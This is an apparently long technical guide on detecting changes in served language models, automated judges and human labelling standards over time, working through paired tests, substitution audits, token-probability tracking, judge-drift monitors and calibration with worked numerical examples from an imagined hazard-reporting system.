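### Whether a bias outlasts the evidence for it

Under Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a class of models shares a bias and a provider controls the model, the audit result can go out of date even though the bias remains.

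The claim of persistence has good support for this one bias. The premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers. In October, the stricter test confirmed it in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini attributes the persistence to the models having learned from similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite degrees, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

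The result may not extend to other biases. Facchini chose the education premium because it was a large effect that all the models shared, which also made it more likely than most to persist. Another effect in the same data seems to have vanished. In 2025, gpt-4.1 favoured founders with French names over those with White American names by 0.30, and in 2026 it showed no such preference, although this change also fails the stricter test. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two waves, and describes their results as a consistency check rather than a confirmation.

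Evidence for a precise claim goes out of date sooner than evidence for a rough one. The claim that gpt-4.1 favours elite founders by 0.47 was probably out of date within a year, but the rougher claim that the model favours them by at least 0.20 held in 15 of the 16 runs, including most of those with successor models. A further test on gpt-4.1 ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the education premium. An organisation that needed only the rougher claim could have kept using it, but it would have had to repeat the audit to know that the claim still held.

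### Logging the version string

The easiest check is to store the requested model name, the version string the provider returned, and the date with every answer. A mismatch reveals some replacements, but a match is only weak evidence that the system is the same, because the string usually identifies the weights and not the hardware or settings used to run them. In Facchini's data, Claude Fable 5.1 changed between September and October while its version string stayed the same.

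*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found changes in a Claude model whose name stayed the same. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. It reasoned at length before 59% of its answers in June and before all of them later. A single overall score could have hidden these changes.

When results change but the model's name doesn't, people may be too quick to blame the provider. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs of the same protocol in May 2026 and eight in June, all on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. All the May runs showed a strong effect, and all the June runs gave exactly zero. The researchers checked the protocol and the model name, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible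 explanation. But exact zeros could also appear if the answer format changed and the researchers' software failed to read it, so the raw answers would be the first thing to examine.

### A paired test on fixed prompts

Running the anchor items again tests behaviour directly. Suppose 180 of the message model's 200 anchors gave the right result in January. In June, 20 that passed now fail and 4 that failed now pass, which leaves 164 correct, a fall of eight percentage points. The usual test for such data is McNemar's exact test. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the items whose result changed, here 24. If the model were the same, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 is:

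p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + C(24,2) + C(24,3) + C(24,4)] ÷ 2²⁴ = 2 × 12,951 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0015

C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 24. If the 180 and the 164 had come from two different sets of prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.02. Pairing gives stronger evidence because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts.

Even if the model hasn't changed, weekly tests have up to an 8% chance of producing a p-value as low as 0.0015 at some point in the year. The p-value calculation also assumes that the anchors weren't chosen because they passed in January. If they were, they could include borderline prompts that passed by luck. These would tend to fail the next time, making an unchanged model appear to have got worse.

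The test can also miss a real change. If 12 anchors had started to fail and 12 others had started to pass, the p-value would be 1, even if 24 changed results were far more than usual. The team should therefore also compare the number of changed results with the number that changed between runs on the first day. The number that change between runs varies a lot between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that 5.16% of verdicts changed between runs of one fixed Claude version and 14.71% between runs of the next. With 200 anchors, that would be about 10 changes for the first version and 29 for the second, so 24 would be suspicious only for the first.

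The anchors that now fail are also worth reading. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", answers that an update turns from right to wrong, which can occur even when average accuracy improves. If most of the 20 new failures concerned electrical hazards, the organisation would need to know that regardless of the average accuracy.

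Anchors are poor at finding intermittent faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it would have affected only one or two prompts, on average, in a run of 200. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same faulty server, so some users had far worse results than that percentage suggests, while others noticed nothing.

### Comparing the distribution of outputs

Scoring an answer only as pass or fail discards most of the information in it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole texts instead. The test uses about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the served model, and the same number from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. It counts, position by position, how often two answers have the same token (a word or part of one). If the model is unchanged, two answers from different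 sources should agree about as often as two from the same source.

In simulations with deliberately altered models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision.

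*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The team ranks that answer among many, typically 100, from an authentic copy of the model that it runs itself. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Running the copy requires the model's weights, so the test can't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude. For those, the only reference is the provider's earlier output, so the team must have saved several answers per prompt on the first day.

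Sensitive tests also pick up harmless differences. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that each part of the hardware and software leaves detectable traces in the generated text. Honest providers also choose different default settings, and *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its alarm threshold so that these choices rarely trigger it. On short answers, with thresholds set this way, adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

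The new method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look improbable for the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time in its four main settings, but never in another setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise test queries and answer them with the claimed model.

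### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to check whether a model had changed. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for a single token, and recorded the probabilities. Because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, they compared the averages of successive groups of 24 requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices they used, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year.

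Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, 34 of them to models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they could have missed smaller changes because they set the alarm threshold high, at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned probabilities.

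*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using near-ties between tokens. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable next token, but for some short inputs two tokens are so close in probability that either can appear. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them still appears. The researchers collected 50 reference answers for each of five such inputs, then three new answers per input each day. If the two tokens are equally likely, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a test with one input would give a false alarm about one day in four. All five inputs would do so on the same day only about once in 1,000 days.

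Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method doesn't work everywhere, since a search of 131 endpoints found no near-ties on about a fifth of them.

Both methods check only the start of an answer, so they can miss a change that affects only its length. They also cannot show whether the provider replaced the model or moved it to new hardware, or whether the message model now misses more hazards. They are useful as a daily alarm for when to run the anchors.

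### Preparing for a withdrawal

Model retirements at least have dates. Facchini read six companies' documentation and contracts and found stated notice periods of zero to six months for generally available models. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. Anthropic promises 60 days, but only in documentation that it can edit, not in its commercial terms. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

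Three months is too short for the monthly labelling plan described earlier, which takes a little over four months to find enough hazards. The team could get a result sooner by having the successor score January's labelled messages and using the paired test to compare the results with the saved scores. This works even after the old model is gone, but it covers only the kinds of message people were sending in January. For newer kinds, such as photographs with short captions, the team has to run both models side by side while the old one is still available. Together AI promises only three days' notice of a redirect, which is enough time to score the saved messages again but not to label many new ones.

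## Checking that an automated judge still scores as it did

The paired test on the anchors works because people have already settled the right answer for each one. For new messages, somebody has to decide which ones report real hazards before a catch rate can be calculated. Suppose the organisation uses an automated judge for this, a served model that labels each message as a hazard or not without access to the message model's score. The judge is cheap enough to label all 10,000 messages a month. On January's messages it finds the same 200 hazards as the human reviewers, 180 of which the message model caught.

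Suppose the judge's provider updates it in June, in a month otherwise identical to January. The new version also counts 40 borderline messages, such as complaints about dim lighting, as hazards. The message model flagged only 12 of those 40, so the measured catch rate is 192 of 240, or 80%. That is low enough to trigger an investigation, although neither the message model nor the messages have changed. An engineer who trusts the figure might replace a model that works, while a team that gets used to blaming the judge might ignore a real fall in the catch rate.

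Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". Even when a team replaces the judge on purpose, a changed score has several possible explanations. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases or do worse on some kinds of case, or the software that reads its answers may handle them differently. Their own experiment had this last problem. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when two judges debated each answer. But the software had counted unreadable first answers as votes for option A without logging them, so nobody can now tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

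A newer judge isn't reliably better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families, and only two showed a significant gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same judge doesn't help much, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 48.2%.

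### Toxicity scores before and after retraining

Researchers met this problem before language models became common as judges. Many used the Perspective API, a scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit retrained from time to time, to measure how toxic a model's output was. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a public dataset of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 and compared the results with scores from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts above the usual cut-off for toxicity had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and since the text was the same, the scorer must have changed.

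The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, had scored each model's output when the model joined, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of the service. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, and the main toxicity figure changed for 13 of the 37 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same outputs.

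Rescoring only some of the data can create a new error. Researchers often used the old published scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then scored the models' responses with the current version of the scoring service. Models looked less toxic this way than when the same version scored both prompts and responses. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set, rescoring it whenever a model is added to the benchmark, and rescoring all the earlier models if its scores change.

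That remedy works only while the service is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. Anyone who wants to compare old Perspective scores with those from a replacement should score the same texts with both by that date.

### Evidence that accumulates by betting

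A control set can show that a judge has changed, but a team that monitors a system continuously also needs a way to decide when to raise an alarm and what caused the change. *Who Drifted* proposes using two monitors. The main monitor tracks the judge's scores on new outputs and raises an alarm if they fall. The second tracks the judge's scores on anchor items, whose human labels stay frozen. In the main set-up, the judge rescores one of 200 anchors, picked at random, after every fifth new item. Since the anchors are fixed, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

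Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. The gap statistic is:

g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human label agree, and a lower value means the judge scored the item lower than people did. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because the method takes the average gap over all the anchors on the first day as a baseline, q, and looks for departures from it. A judge that has always scored items slightly higher than people do therefore causes no alarm.

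The evidence works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. It starts at 1, and each anchor reading multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the method sets using only earlier readings. This bet gains when the judge becomes stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed gains when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a one-in-40 chance of reaching 40, however long the game lasts. The team can therefore check the evidence after every reading and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

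The alarm threshold depends on the number of bets. If the judge scores each item on two qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, there are four bets, two for each quality. With a threshold of 40, each bet has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever causing a false alarm, so the chance that any of the four does is at most 4 in 40, or 10%. In general, the threshold is 2R ÷ α, where R is the number of qualities and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

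Suppose the judge used to match the human labels on average, so q is 0.5, and now scores every anchor 0.2 lower, so g is 0.4. With λ at 2, the largest bet the method allows here, each reading multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The evidence is about 38.3 after 20 readings and 46 after 21, so it passes the alarm threshold of 40 at the 21st reading, roughly 105 new items after the change. Real readings vary, and one where g is 0.6 would multiply the evidence by 0.8. In a simulation with a shift of 0.25 and a higher threshold, the median delay was 120 items.

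The method then combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

- **none**, if neither alarm goes off;
- **judge**, if the anchor alarm goes off, unless it comes too long after the main alarm;
- **system**, if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within a set number of items, called the guard window.

With a guard window of 300 items, a main alarm at item 500 and an anchor alarm at item 700 give the verdict "judge". If the anchor alarm came at item 900, the verdict would be "system". The team therefore has to wait 300 items after a main alarm before it can attribute the alarm to the system. If both the judge and the system have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main alarm relied on a judge that had changed. This verdict doesn't rule out a change in the system, so the team has to check the system again after dealing with the judge.

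### How often the method found the right cause

*Who Drifted* tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items from a dataset of AI assistants' replies with human ratings, with a change after the first 300 items. One test imitated a silent version change by switching the judge from one Google model, gemini-3.1-pro, to another, gemini-3.5-flash. The verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items. In another test, the same judge received a stricter prompt to reserve the top mark for flawless work. The verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs and "system" in the other 10. In half of the 120 runs, the system had also got worse.

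The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because the new judge was slightly more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. The change could therefore hardly have produced a verdict of "system", as the paper acknowledges. The alarm also seems to have come before the change in two of the 60 runs, since the method's detection rate for these changes is 97% in a separate comparison. The strict prompt is a better test because it lowered the scores and could set off the main alarm. The result depended on the guard window. With a window of 50 items instead of 300, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 29 of the 120 runs.

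On a second dataset of text summaries, the method got all 120 strict-prompt runs right but detected the version change in only 50 of 60 runs.

The number of anchor readings matters even more. With 50 anchors and one reading every 20 items, the method detected only 4 of 60 version changes. When a simulated judge became much harsher, the method with the same sparse anchors wrongly blamed the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. The paper's proofs limit only the error of blaming the judge when only the system has changed, although its conclusion describes a guarantee against blaming the system for a change in the judge. Protection against wrongly blaming the system depends on having enough anchor readings and a wide enough guard window.

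The strongest argument for the betting method is that it gives far fewer false alarms than ordinary practice. Teams commonly compare the most recent readings with the baseline at the 5% significance level, and repeat the test after each new reading. This gave a false alarm on 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because every repetition was another chance to be wrong. The betting method gave false alarms on 2 of 60 such streams. The weekly anchor runs described earlier have a milder form of the same problem, with two or three false alarms expected a year. If the team accumulated evidence by betting instead, it could limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

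However, in one test the method detected only 41 of 60 real declines in the system, and most of the other 19 went unnoticed. It also pools anchors from all topics, so it is slower to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as electrical hazards.

### Three ways a new judge can differ from the old one

After a verdict of "judge", the team still has to decide what to do with the old scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when a new version of a judge replaces an old one. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) score a fixed set of 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Since the proposals and the models' weights were fixed, the differences in scores came from the change of version or from random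 variation between runs.

They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

In this formula, z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight of each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers every total, and g (here a function, not the gap statistic) turns the total into the final score. A new version of the judge can change any of these, and each change needs a different remedy.

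If only b changes, every proposal's score shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same, so the team can calibrate by converting old scores into new ones.

A change in the judge's weights, w, can change how it ranks items. Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 6 each, and the new one, which gives more weight to novelty, gives them a 5 and a 7. No conversion can turn the same old score into two different new ones, so the team has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

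If g becomes nearly flat, the new judge gives almost everything the same score. Converting its scores is then pointless, and the team shouldn't use it for that task.

Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top selection (the best-scoring 30%) changed. Its average score had moved 0.45 standard deviations towards leniency, a shift that alone would have looked like something calibration could fix. Its explanations wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of scoring, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the lost spread in scores.

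The 59% is weaker evidence than the 93%. When most proposals have the same score, the tie-breaking rule decides much of the top selection. Also, 38% of the top selection changed between two runs of the old version. After allowing for such variation, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of the turnover to the new version.

Qwen came closest to a uniform shift in scores, with the new version more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 ranked the proposals in a different order from its predecessor, and was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The study did not support the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. In two later tests on served models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than its v4-flash.

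### An audit before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which kind of change has occurred before the new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a small set of anchors several times, and the team then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or the averages for sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new judge |
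| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's rankings agree between repeat runs | Rescore the old items or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate using the anchors |

About 24 anchors are enough for a judge that works properly, if the set deliberately includes both sound and flawed items. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws contained only sound or only flawed items, which made it impossible to compare the two groups.

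The researchers settled on the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. For both, the audit found no loss of resolution and recommended calibration. They tested this recommendation for the GPT pair on 220 other proposals, where calibration reduced disagreement over accept-or-reject decisions from 33% to 19%.

These two tests used the thresholds for resolution and origin but not the one for order. If the order threshold had been applied literally, both the GPT and Qwen pairs would have needed rescoring, because in each pair the versions agreed with each other slightly less than with themselves. A team that adopts the audit should therefore decide in advance how large that difference must be to justify rescoring. For Qwen, calibration could correct most of the average shift when Zhang and Yang fitted it on enough ordinary proposals,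 but a linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had moved. A team can therefore calibrate if it reports only an average, but should rescore if it acts on individual scores.

The organisation kept January's messages, so the new version of the hazard judge can easily rescore them. If it finds 240 hazards, 192 of which the message model caught, then January's catch rate by the new judge's standard was also 80%, and the apparent fall from 90% came entirely from the change of judge. Human reviewers can then read the 40 additional messages to decide which version follows the written definition of a hazard.

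### When anchors misstate the shift in real cases

A shift in scores on the anchors can be larger or smaller than the shift on the cases the judge normally scores, so a team can't treat it as an upper or lower limit. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On the wider pool the difference was only 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero. Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average difference depended on how many of each the set contained. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45 standard deviations) than on the wider pool (0.73).

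The better method is to have both versions score the same random sample of recent cases while the old one is still available. This measures the difference between the versions without human labels, which are necessary only to find out which version is closer to the intended standard.

The sample also has to come from the task the judge is used for. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave almost all the proposals the same score, but an audit on code would not have revealed this fault. When the model reviewed 48 pieces of code, its most common score made up only 31% of the results, although the model was considerably more lenient than its predecessor.

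A judge can also become less reliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses agreement with the intended human standard because the cases have changed. Such a judge might mislabel many of the hazards that people report by sending photographs. The team can't detect this with January's anchors, so it also needs new human labels on current messages. Those labels need checking too, since the people who supply them may have changed their standards.

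### Reusing a judge's calibration for another model

If a judge's error rates are known, a team can correct its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The labels give the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks as correct) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong). If the judge marks a share p of a model's answers as correct, the estimate of the true share is:

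(p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another model's scores saves labelling, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose two models draft replies to people who report hazards, and 60% of each model's replies are correct. For model A, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so it marks 62% of the replies as correct, and the formula gives the right answer of 60%. Model B writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts more of its wrong replies, so the specificity falls to 0.6 while the sensitivity stays at 0.9. The judge now marks 70% as correct. With A's error rates, the corrected figure for B is (0.70 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. The correction therefore increases B's lead from 8 points to about 11, although the models are equally good.

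The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, determines how much the correction magnifies such an error. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case from comparing Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from two judges put it about 12 points behind. Correcting those scores with error rates shared between the models widened the gap to 33 and 22 points. The confidence intervals for both corrected results excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically significant. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

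Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Another correction method, which combines the human labels with the judge's scores, gave better results using separate labels for each model. In biology, it at least put the right model ahead, although it made the lead about three times too large. Measuring J for each model also requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

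Similar problems arise when a team moves a judge to another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested mappings from a judge's stated confidence to the probability that an answer is correct, using 13 judges and eight kinds of task. They report a "harm rate" of 0.34 for mappings fitted on one task and applied to another, compared with 0.09 for mappings fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. The comparison is limited because the second kind of mapping was also simpler and each test used only 24 answers. But their formal test for whether an old mapping had failed detected only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labels. A team with a few labels from a new task should therefore use them to fit a new mapping rather than to test the old one.

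## Recognising a change in the standards

Human labels are the reference for both the message model and its automated judge, so a change in how people label affects every figure the team reports. Somebody may rewrite the definition of a hazard, or reviewers may come to expect something different while the written definition stays the same. Both are norm changes. A reviewer may also label the same message differently on different days for no particular reason, which is a measurement problem but can produce similar figures.

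### A wider definition of a hazard

Suppose that in July the safety team decides to count near misses as hazards. A message about a box that fell from a shelf and hit nobody now counts. July's messages are otherwise identical to January's, and the model is the same. The wider definition adds 120 messages, of which the model already flags 36:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 200 | 320 |
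| Hazards the model flags | 180 | 216 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 67.5% |
| All flagged messages | 670 | 670 |
| Share of flags that are real hazards | 27% | 32% |

The catch rate is now far below 80%, the level at which the team investigates, although neither the model nor the messages changed. The share of flags that are correct went up because 36 flags that used to count as false alarms now count as correct. Raising the flagging threshold could also lower the catch rate and increase the share of correct flags, but it would reduce the number of flags, which is still 670.

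To confirm the cause, someone has to apply both definitions to the same messages. This takes little work for July, because everything that was a hazard under the old definition is still one, so reviewers need to apply the old definition only to the 320 messages they have just labelled as hazards. January takes much more work, because the near misses are scattered among 9,800 messages that reviewers labelled harmless, and a random 1,000 of those would contain only about 12. If the definition had become narrower instead, January would be the easier month, and reviewers would need to reread only its 200 hazards. Recording the type of event with each label, such as injury, damage or near miss, would let the team recount under either definition without rereading any messages.

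The model misses 84 of the 120 near misses, so it is poor at a task the organisation now cares about, but the 67.5% is not evidence that it has got worse.

### Written rules and unwritten expectations

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people recognise but can't put into words that everyone would accept. The two can conflict. On a road with a posted limit of 65 mph, drivers may expect one another to do 75, and the same driver may follow the sign one day and the traffic the next. Similarly, the written definition might include wet floors, while the reviewers have stopped counting them because cleaners usually arrive within minutes.

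Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a written rule, and the change usually has a date. If reviewers' unwritten standard changes, their old labels and the reasons they gave are the only record of the old standard, which is another reason to keep the anchors' labels frozen. Telling reviewers to return to that standard may not work if they could never state it.

Replacing the reviewers may not help either. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a group adopt its norms by watching what others approve and disapprove of. If so, new reviewers will learn the team's current reading of the definition from their colleagues. A term's meaning can also shift outside the organisation. Li and colleagues cite research on hate speech, whose forms and targets change in ways that a fixed test set can't capture.

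### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The best evidence that expectations can shift without any change in the rules comes from Chatbot Arena. On this public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated snapshots or models with a single published set of weights.

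For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rankings remained stable. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen during the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, but those months had few votes and a small set of early models. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces more rejections, but voters don't need a threshold to choose the better of two answers.

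The rise persisted after accounting for harder prompts, which could have had the same effect. It was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompts' language, length and difficulty, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. Votes from the same network address, a proxy for the same person, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise did not come only from new visitors replacing old ones. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

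The data don't include the text of the prompts, so some increase in difficulty may have gone unmeasured. They also can't show whether voters demanded more or just noticed more flaws, but for anyone using the votes to monitor a model, both are changes in the voters.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 fixed models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse. The correction removes anything that affects all models equally, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't indicate what caused the rise. It still makes results from different months easier to compare.

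Deciding whether a message reports a hazard is an absolute judgement, like voting "both are bad", so the message model's labels can drift in the same way. The team can mix unmarked anchor items into the reviewers' normal work and check whether their labels change. It can also ask reviewers which of two messages is more serious. If they still rank the messages in the same order but label more of them as hazards, their threshold has probably moved.

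### How much people vary by chance

Chen and colleagues could average over more than a million votes. A shift is much harder to tell from chance with a few reviewers, as a smaller study shows. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea. The researchers did not know they would see that idea again.

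The researchers' ratings of the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 on a 0–10 scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01 (p = 0.121), so there may have been no shift. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. The weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

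Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but this gain became a loss of 0.16 when they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the unchanged idea.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gain was transient is stronger than the data support. The interval for the corrected result, from −0.77 to 0.45, still includes a gain of 0.29. Subtracting the change on a single idea also adds that idea's noise to the result. The unchanged idea was still worth including, because without it nobody would have known that greater leniency could explain the whole improvement. Several unchanged ideas per person would have given a more precise estimate.

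Random inconsistency is especially misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose January's labels are correct, and a tired team later mislabels one message in 200, regardless of its content. The team misses one of the 200 hazards but labels 49 of the 9,800 harmless messages as hazards. The count of hazards rises to 248, of which the model has flagged about 182, so its measured catch rate falls from 90% to 73%. An analyst could easily mistake this for the effect of a wider definition of a hazard.

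The anchor set described earlier is less vulnerable because half of its messages are hazards, so careless errors should go in both directions. Suppose that in July the reviewers relabel the 200 anchors without seeing the old labels, and change 14 from harmless to hazard and two from hazard to harmless. By the paired test used earlier for the model, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 240 times (p = 0.004), which suggests that the reviewers now interpret "hazard" more broadly.

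The test assumes the two halves are equally hard to label. If the harmless anchors are mostly borderline and the hazards mostly obvious, noise alone will produce more changes in one direction. The same reviewers should therefore label the set again a week or two later. If about as many labels change in that week or two as changed between January and July, and they split between the two directions in a similar way, the evidence for a shift is weak.

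### When a changed judgement is a reason to update

Even a real shift in judgement may not deserve to become the new standard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using decisions about who should receive a kidney. Participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical patients who differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, life expectancy after the transplant and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

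On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give different answers in two rounds 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even if their view hasn't changed.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple decision model to each person's answers in each session. Roughly half the participants gave fairly stable answers, and they tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system trained on their choices should probably give less weight to the later ones. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers the better guide. Their choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too.

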